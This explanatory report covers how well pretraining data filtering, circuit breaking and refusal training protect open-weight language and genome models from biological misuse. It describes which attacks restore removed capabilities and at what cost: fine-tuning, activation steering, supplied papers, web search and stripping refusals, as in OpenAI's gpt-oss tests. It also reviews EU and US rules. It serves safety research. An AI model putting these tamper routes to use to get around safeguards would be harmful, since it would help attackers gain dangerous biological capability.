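In a plain-language account of their work, O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering. They don't expect this resistance to survive unlimited training on good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little data. They think collecting good text might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need an expert's help, and that text on genuinely dangerous subjects would be harder to get than the papers they used. Nobody has measured the cost or difficulty. An AI agent that can search the scientific literature would presumably make collecting the text cheaper.

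One kind of attack, which alters the model's internal activity as it processes a question but leaves its parameters unchanged, worked better than the researchers expected. It raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when they were given one answer at a time, so the altered models may only have become better at guessing. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts that contain a series of worked examples.

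### Information that the user supplies

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given to it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models scored close to guessing without the summary, but when given it, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Someone could therefore get around part of the protection by connecting a filtered model to a search engine.

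Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when the user supplied the missing information, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. A model with both defences resisted supplied information alone and fine-tuning alone, but no defence in the study withstood the two attacks combined. Fine-tuning can disable circuit breaking, and filtering the training data doesn't stop the model from using information the user supplies.

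The researchers point out that a person who can find a dangerous paper with a search engine gains little from a model that only repeats what it says. This is a fair point about their own experiment, where a non-expert could easily answer the questions from the summary provided. It is less convincing for a real project, where a model could compare many papers, explain them and apply them to a particular problem. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, it trained the model to search the web, because its earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves results on biology tests.

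The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model. A developer could serve one filtered model to everybody and let it read a separate database of sensitive papers only when it is answering approved scientists.

### Why OpenAI saw no effect

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. For its training data, the company reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous material and cut several collections of biology text to about half their usual amount. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model trained without that cut. The two models did about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics, and also on biology after OpenAI trained both not to refuse.

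OpenAI concluded that reducing the biology data had brought no easy gains in safety. It also saw a possible advantage in this result, because an attacker who restored the missing text might not gain much either.

OpenAI's comparison tested the effect of halving the text in each collection, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on a set of hazardous subjects. After the halving, a fact that appeared in 50 papers will probably still appear in about 25. The two OpenAI models also differed in more than their biology data, and those other differences could easily have hidden a loss of a few points. The result covers only the halving, and the effect of the GPT-4o filter on hazardous material remains unknown.

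A controlled experiment supports the idea that removing only half of the unwanted data achieves little. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 800 million parameters and tried to keep four specialised subjects, including virology, out of them. In one version they labelled only half of the training data, so about half of the specialised text got past the filter. These filtered models predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

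Roland and colleagues propose a method that works better when labels are missing. They add a small separate module to the model for each sensitive subject. Labelled text on that subject always trains the module but only sometimes trains the rest of the model. A developer can then delete the module before publishing the parameters. When half of the labels were missing, deleting the module left the model equal to one that had completed 60% of its training. They suspect that once a module starts to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on its subject.

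Casper and colleagues take the gpt-oss result to suggest that how well filtering works depends heavily on how a developer does it. They add that developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another did not.

### Does filtering work better on larger models?

*Deep Ignorance* tested only one size of model. Several groups have since trained series of models to see whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. The studies of language models use harmless subjects in place of dangerous ones, mostly because small models perform too poorly on dangerous subjects for a filter to make a measurable difference.

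Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data and tried to keep biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing single words and phrases. The second method keeps the rest of a document that mentions medicine only in passing.

Both methods worked better on larger models. At the largest size, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. The model trained without medical words and phrases did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities.

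Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind on the subjects removed from their training data, but not on other subjects. This part of the study is indirect evidence about biology, because the researchers removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language but not virology.

The researchers' explanation is that small models mostly learn how language works, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects, which a filter can keep from them. Restoring the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning was also harder in larger models. But the researchers fine-tuned models of every size on the same small amount of text, so the larger models received less fine-tuning relative to their original training.

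If filtering leaves a model knowing nothing about a subject, it may be hard to teach the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford tested this with medical questions. The model trained without medical words and phrases learned to refuse them about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, and it still answered other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who wants to combine filtering with refusals therefore has a reason to filter out words and phrases rather than whole documents.

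Filtering looks much weaker in other tests. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents, then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make a filtered model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion parameters needed around 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models had not caught up after 305 million.

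Most of this difference probably comes from how success was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text. To answer questions correctly, it needs particular facts, which may appear only a few times in a large collection. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had also learned from educational web pages, while the attacker's model was trained on research papers and tested on more of them. The attacker's model could therefore have overtaken the unfiltered one partly by learning the style of research papers.

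Glarou and Jaggi use the removed documents as a further defence. At regular intervals during pretraining, they make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. In the largest model, this raised the amount of text the attacker needed to about 2 million tokens, 20 times as much as with filtering alone. In the smallest model it only tripled the amount, so the method seems to work better in larger models. It damaged the model's knowledge of biology somewhat more than filtering did. Two million tokens is still only about the length of 15 novels, so the method would delay a determined attacker very little.

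The largest language models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has roughly 17 times as many. The trend favours filtering, but a developer of a leading model would have to extrapolate it far beyond the sizes tested.

### Genome models

Filtering training data is the main safeguard that makers of genome models use. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left out a large class of viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests that includes the graded hold-outs, and used it to measure how much protection this filtering gave.

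One test measures how well the model predicts the effects of mutations. Laboratories have made thousands of altered versions of viral proteins and measured how well each one works. Researchers rank the versions by these measurements and by the model's plausibility scores, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Evo 2 as published averaged 0.034, so its scores were almost useless for this purpose. After the researchers fine-tuned it on viral sequences, at a computing cost of around a hundred dollars, it averaged 0.164, close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose makers had not removed these viruses from its training data.

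The researchers also trained a linear probe on Evo 2's internal activity, without changing the model. The probe reached 0.159. They concluded that the model had probably learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining despite the filter, and that its ordinary scores did not reflect that knowledge.

The probe is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers trained it on a small share of the laboratory measurements and tested it on others from the same experiments. They gave ESM 2 no such measurements, so the comparison is uneven. They also ran a control with a Llama language model not specifically trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher, which puts Llama at about 0.10. A good part of the probe's score could therefore come from the measurements and the text of the sequences alone.

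Evo 2 evidently added something, but not necessarily knowledge of the missing viruses. It may have learned from the genes of many other organisms which kinds of change usually damage a protein, and some of those rules should apply to viruses too.

A similar probe for virulence gave a correlation of up to 0.46, compared with about 0.26 for Llama. The probe covered strains of only one virus, so it may not work for others. Fine-tuning greatly improved Evo 2's ability to predict that virus's sequences but hardly changed the virulence result. Predicting a sequence well and predicting its virulence are evidently different abilities, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

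In the graded hold-outs, the gains from fine-tuning carried over well to close relatives of the new data but poorly to distant ones. Someone who wants to restore a filtered ability therefore needs some sequences from close relatives of the target, but not every sequence the developer removed.

The researchers warn against overstating the recovered abilities, describing the correlations as modest and the model as not readily exploitable. Wei, Siegel and Henderson repeat the warning for general readers in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, where they say a correlation of about 0.2 is far too low for reliable malicious use. A correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the measured ranking. But ESM 2, which was trained without a filter, did about equally badly, so Evo 2's weakness is not good evidence that filtering made it safe.

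In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a separate experiment on Evo 2. They fine-tuned one copy on viruses that infect people and another on viruses that infect only bacteria, then tested both on viruses that were in neither copy's training data. The copy fine-tuned on human viruses predicted the new sequences slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

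The same copy also did a little better than chance at predicting one property of mutations in an unfamiliar virus. Given one mutation with the property and one without, it would rank them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 80% for a specialised tool. Black and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can restore some of the ability that filtering was supposed to prevent. An attacker would do better at this task with the specialised tool.

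### A test with an unfiltered twin

None of these experiments could show how Evo 2 would have performed if its makers had left the viruses in. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved this problem by training their own models. The team, largely from the UK's AI Security Institute, SecureBio and Oxford, used protein models, which learn from chains of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) much as genome models learn from DNA. For each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained one model on all the data and others with various groups of viral proteins removed.

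Filtering reduced what the models could do with viruses, and the reduction was greater in larger models. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196. For models trained without any viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071. Filtered and unfiltered models improved equally with size on proteins from other organisms. A developer who filters can therefore expect a larger model to fall further behind an unfiltered one on viruses while improving almost normally on other proteins.

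Most of the losses came from a single family of viruses, the one that the unfiltered models had predicted best. For nearly all the other families, the researchers couldn't be sure that filtering had affected predictions about mutations. Filtering can't remove an ability that the model would not have had anyway, which may be one reason it has looked weak in tests of models that perform poorly on viruses.

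Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost capability. The computing time cost about a dollar for a model with 150 million parameters, about ten dollars for one with 650 million, and less than a hundred dollars for the largest. The cost rises quickly with size, so it might become a real obstacle for very much larger models. But it starts low, and biological models are usually far smaller than leading language models.

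Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned a filtered model without any viral data, using laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which no filter against viruses would exclude. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. In a second set of tests, it closed 33% of the gap. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so filtering still made a difference. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, harmless text restored nothing. The gain from non-viral proteins supports the suspicion that Evo 2's probe relied partly on general knowledge of proteins.

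The study is limited because the researchers trained each model only once and for less time than the original models of this design, which is not among the best for viruses. They think longer training would have increased the effect of filtering. They also left out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most relevant sequences are public.

### Why the results differ

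Casper and colleagues suggest that how long a filter's protection lasts depends on how much it removes. Removing an entire scientific domain, as in *Deep Ignorance*, seems to create a durable safeguard, but removing a narrow topic, as they say the work on Evo 2 did, does not. A narrow filter leaves in related material, from which the model can easily recover what was removed.

This explains the hold-out results well, but not the other results. Evo 2's developers removed a very large class of viruses, and Maiwald and colleagues removed every viral protein and their close relatives in other organisms, yet fine-tuning still undid the filtering. Broader filters did help a little. In the 650-million-parameter models, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest and did 1.6 times as much damage to the models' predictions of viral proteins.

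The size of the attack explains part of the disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues' models were attacked with about one token of fine-tuning for every 1,800 tokens of pretraining. The larger protein models needed around a billion tokens to recover fully, or about one for every 300. If Maiwald and colleagues had stopped at one for every 1,800, they might have reported that their larger models resisted tampering. The comparison is rough, because a protein token is a single amino acid while a text token is often a whole word. Still, *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show what would have happened with several times as much fine-tuning.

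The effect of filtering also depends on the kind of knowledge. Many facts in a biology exam can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that never read them can only guess. But proteins follow physical and evolutionary rules that hold across living things, and a model can learn many of these rules from harmless examples. If this is right, filtering should work best against specific facts and worst against general skills. The multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance* hardly measure skills such as troubleshooting an experiment.

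O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from behaviour. Other groups had removed insulting and otherwise harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. A model doesn't need rare facts to be rude or to go along with a bad request, so withholding information can't prevent such behaviour. Filtering therefore can't replace refusal training, even in a model that lacks the most dangerous knowledge.

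In practice, how well leaving data out protects a model probably depends most on how easily an attacker can get that data. Scientists share viral sequences in public databases, so collecting them may take an afternoon, while hazardous know-how that is scattered through the literature or was never written down could take months of expert work to collect.

Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data, in addition to filtering. One of their results suggests that controlling data could help. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models became worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others, so a model seems to need data from a family to become good at it. Restricting that data would hinder attackers as well as developers, but it could do little about sequences that are already public.

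## How have such tests been used in release decisions and rules?

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer attacking its own open-weight model before deciding whether to publish it. The company judged that, even after the attack, the model remained below its danger threshold and added little to what people could already do with downloadable models. European law now requires developers of the most capable models to assess biological risks, but largely lets them choose the tests. US federal law does not require such tests.

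### The question OpenAI asked

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported only how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers instead tried to find out how capable a skilled, well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss. They trained one copy only to stop refusing, and another to also search the web and do well at biology.

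They compared the results with two baselines. The first was o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its High level for biology. If the attacked gpt-oss did no better than a refusal-free o3, it was presumably below High too. The second was a set of three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). This comparison estimates marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools already allow.

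The copy trained in biology had mixed results on OpenAI's four tests:

| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Above the baseline of about 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge (biologists' unwritten know-how) | Above a strong individual expert (63%), not above the experts' most common answers (80%) | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
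| ProtocolQA | Below the baseline of 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below the threshold of about 36% | Lower | Clearly higher |

Most of the improvement over the released model came from removing refusals and from web search. The researchers also ran several copies of the model on each question and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the scores.

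SecureBio then ran its own tests. On four sets of knowledge questions, the attacked gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search. SecureBio also tested the model on longer design problems and tasks for agents, and had people probe it by hand. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio found gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1 but less reliable and thorough than o3.

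### Why OpenAI published the model

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level even after the attack. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capability of open-weight models, because on most of the tests at least one existing model, unattacked, came close to the attacked version of gpt-oss. The researchers accepted that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new capability.

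It makes sense to consider marginal risk because, if an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding a new one does little to stop an attacker and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. But the comparison is reliable only if the new and existing models are both measured well, and here the measurements were uneven.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rival models in their ordinary state, without fine-tuning the rivals or giving them the same tools. The researchers point out that this mostly favoured gpt-oss. A rival that scored as well without fine-tuning would probably score better with it, so gpt-oss would add even less risk than the figures suggest. This reasoning is sound for marginal risk, but the tests did not measure how dangerous the rivals could become, which is what a government or a biosecurity specialist would most want to know.

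Two models can also have similar test scores when one is much easier to use. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b so that it runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs far more hardware. An attacker with little money might gain more from gpt-oss than its scores suggest. But gpt-oss often made things up. Without web search, it gave wrong answers to 78% of a set of simple factual questions, and a novice might not notice such mistakes. The researchers list ease of use and invented answers among the factors their comparison left out.

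The attack may also have fallen short of the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete and their tools basic. They did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining, which might have raised the scores further. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss clearly outscored every other open-weight model tested, with or without the attack. That result is evidence against the claim that the release changed little, although the scores were still below the expert threshold.

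### A baseline that keeps rising

When developers compare each model with its predecessors, the level of risk they accept can rise with every release. Suppose ten developers in turn each release an open-weight model that scores three points higher than the best one available, and each considers three points negligible. The best open-weight score would rise by 30 points, even though no single decision looked reckless.

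The baseline changed even during OpenAI's study. At first the company mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, and gpt-oss did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the attacked version of gpt-oss. This strengthened the case for release, although gpt-oss was no less capable than before. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then, so this part of the argument depends on OpenAI's own tests.

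The researchers warn that open-weight models could reach the High or even Critical level in this way, so developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did apply an absolute limit, since its advisers had to be satisfied that gpt-oss was below High. A fixed limit stops the gradual rise as long as the developer doesn't change it and outsiders can know what it is.

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss before the release and asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it decides by a "holistic process" that also considers threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds in advance but didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them, so outsiders could not tell which results would have counted as High. The choice of criteria matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline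 on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed. Without it, the case that o3 and gpt-oss were below High would have relied heavily on TroubleshootingBench, a new test with 52 questions.

### What the outside reviewers could change

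OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to critique its method while it could still change it. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. In response, the company fixed a flaw in ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were, gave the attacked model more training aimed at that kind of test, and reported refusals separately from other failures. METR considers five of its six urgent requests met and the sixth, for clear criteria, only partly met.

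The review was useful but narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the model was wise. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to show OpenAI its account before publishing it. METR removed one passage, about how the paper had changed between drafts, but says that its conclusions stayed the same.

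METR also points out that OpenAI's study assumed a well-funded attacker but left out anyone with even more resources, such as a biotechnology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the result. Someone with bad intentions could download that version and start with a more capable model without paying for the training.

### Other open-weight releases

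Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. They worry that without a common practice, developers will miss dangerous abilities or be tempted to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary tests.

Their review mainly describes the situation in 2025. No comparable biological test has been found for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo, three of the most prominent open-weight models of late 2026. A company may still have run one privately or published the results where few people look.

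Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, did take a precaution against a different risk, hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Government agencies had tested the previous model, Kimi K3, on cybersecurity, and TechInformed reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in those tests.

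Amazon's safety framework sets a threshold for help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and commits the company to applying "appropriate safeguards" if a model crosses it. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite, one of Amazon's hosted models, under this framework. The commitment is meaningful for a hosted model, but the only reliable response for an open-weight model would be to keep its parameters private.

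Amazon could also defend Ergo on grounds of marginal risk, arguing that it adds little danger because Kimi K3.1 Pro was available first and does better on several tests. This argument works only if someone has measured how dangerous an attacker could make the baseline model, which here is Kimi. If nobody has, Amazon would be comparing two unknown risks. Each developer has an incentive to leave the expense of that testing to the others.

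### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most capable open-weight models are now a few months behind the best hosted ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on general benchmarks and Ergo about six. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. The estimates of six to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cited earlier are now out of date for general ability.

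A lead can disappear quickly. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, announced in October, scored higher on a widely used general index than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only the month before (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

The lag varies a great deal by subject. Alongside Ergo, Amazon (2026) published results from two tests, neither of which measures hazardous biology. On the software engineering test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, both ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 71.2%. On the test of scientific tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%, Kimi 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%, while Mistral Large 4 scored 3.1%. Kimi was far behind GPT-6 Astra in science, but far ahead of two hosted models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which both scored below 10%.

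These figures suggest that open-weight models may already have passed the point OpenAI's researchers warned about. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, almost 17 months ago, and every estimate of the lag is shorter than that. Unless open-weight models are much further behind in biology than in other subjects, someone has probably published a model that OpenAI would have treated as High in 2025. Only a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss could confirm this.

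### What the European Union asks

The EU AI Act imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Those who drafted the detailed guidance assumed that only about five to 15 companies would be affected. Publishing a model's parameters does not exempt its provider from these duties.

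According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must evaluate their models to find systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other security threats. ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* reports that the European Commission cites lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons as an example of a systemic risk.

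A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, to elicit their models' abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and to use safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning to a degree that suits how they release the model. The Code therefore calls for both capability and safeguard evaluations, but it does not specify which biology tests to run, how large an attack budget to allow or what score is too high.

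Signing the Code could save companies paperwork, as CSET expects regulators to assume that companies following it comply with the Act. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they meet the same duties.

The Commission is also paying for new tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the EU's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These contracts should give regulators tests that no developer controls. However, SecureBio also tests models for OpenAI and built several of the best-known benchmarks, so a gap in its approach could affect developers and governments in both the EU and the US.

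### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI examined these rules in October 2026 and found three obstacles to effective oversight. Evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, human baselines and reporting formats. Evaluations cover trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary use. Regulators also have little information about how companies watch for biological risks and respond to them before and after release.

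GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five areas. It wants companies to test the versions they offer to trusted customers. Such a test would need to cover how companies vet applicants as well as the model, because someone who gets through with false credentials may face looser safeguards.

Companies should also set up procedures for monitoring biological risk after release, passing warnings to people who can act on them, and reporting incidents. A single test at launch is not enough, because SecureBio's repeated BioTIER tests show that a hosted system's refusal rate can change by more than 20 percentage points within weeks. With an open-weight model, the developer can still track published attacks and modified copies.

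GovAI's third priority is for companies to report how well their safeguards work and how well they withstand biological misuse. Companies would currently find this difficult to do consistently. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

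The fourth priority is to link each capability threshold to a specific response. OpenAI didn't publish its criteria for gpt-oss, for example, so readers can't check whether a result should have led to a different decision. Finally, GovAI wants companies to report in a standard format how much their models help people with biology. This would make it easier to notice when companies define "novice" differently, such as a biology undergraduate or someone who has never taken a science course.

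Companies could adopt most of these practices without new rules, but some of the recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing further guidance or revising the Code. A drawback of standard formats is that developers would have a reason to fit their models and safeguards to the benchmarks they had to report.

### Biological tools and fixed triggers

The European rules may not cover genome and protein models. The AI Act mentions biological sequences among the kinds of data to consider when deciding whether a model carries systemic risk. But the Commission's guidelines describe a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model that produces only protein sequences doesn't meet the second condition. Tech Policy Press says the guidelines therefore contradict the aims of the Act.

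*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading protein model and finds the wording of the Act ambiguous. It concludes that it would be desirable for providers of ESM3 and similar models to have the same duties as providers of the most capable language models. The main objection is that protein models are far more specialised than chat assistants, so rules written for the largest AI companies could heavily burden a university laboratory. A rule that applied only to biological models above a capability threshold would avoid some of this burden, because most such models would never reach it.

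In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), Lee and five colleagues at RAND propose "if-then" rules for the United States and elsewhere. They find that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in biological AI, and that current policy can't respond to a new hazardous capability in near real time. Their rules would therefore set the response in advance. Each rule names a hazardous capability, the level at which it becomes worrying, and the actions policymakers would take at that level. The proposal also includes preparations to make before a tool reaches that level.

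Specialists at workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* had already strongly supported "if-then" rules and wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable signs of danger. An earlier recommendation to the US government applied the same idea to data. Officials would start watching for a hazardous skill once someone collected a dataset that could teach it to a model. This could give more warning, since a biological model usually needs suitable data before it can become good at a task.

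Any such rule has to specify which version of a tool to test and, if the tool's weights are open, how much testers may spend on modifying it (the attack budget). Suppose a rule applied to any open-weight genome model whose predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins had a correlation above 0.1 with laboratory measurements. Evo 2's correlation averaged 0.034 as published and 0.164 after fine-tuning that cost about $100, so the rule would apply to Evo 2 only if testers were allowed to spend that $100.

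Fixed thresholds can also be wrong. One that is too low would restrict useful research, and one that covers the wrong ability would give false reassurance while a more dangerous ability went unnoticed. Officials would have to revise the rules as the science changed. Still, a published threshold gives outsiders something definite to criticise, which OpenAI's "holistic process" did not.

### What US law requires

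No federal law requires a developer to test a model for biological risk before releasing it, and cooperation with government testers is voluntary. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none has become law.

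Some states have passed laws that go further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with biological weapons. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a score above which a company may not release a model. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

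California's definition of catastrophic risk allows for marginal risk by excluding information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A company can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a rival's open-weight model that would give the same answer. If regulators apply the definition as written, it prevents accepted risk from rising gradually as each new model is compared with the last.
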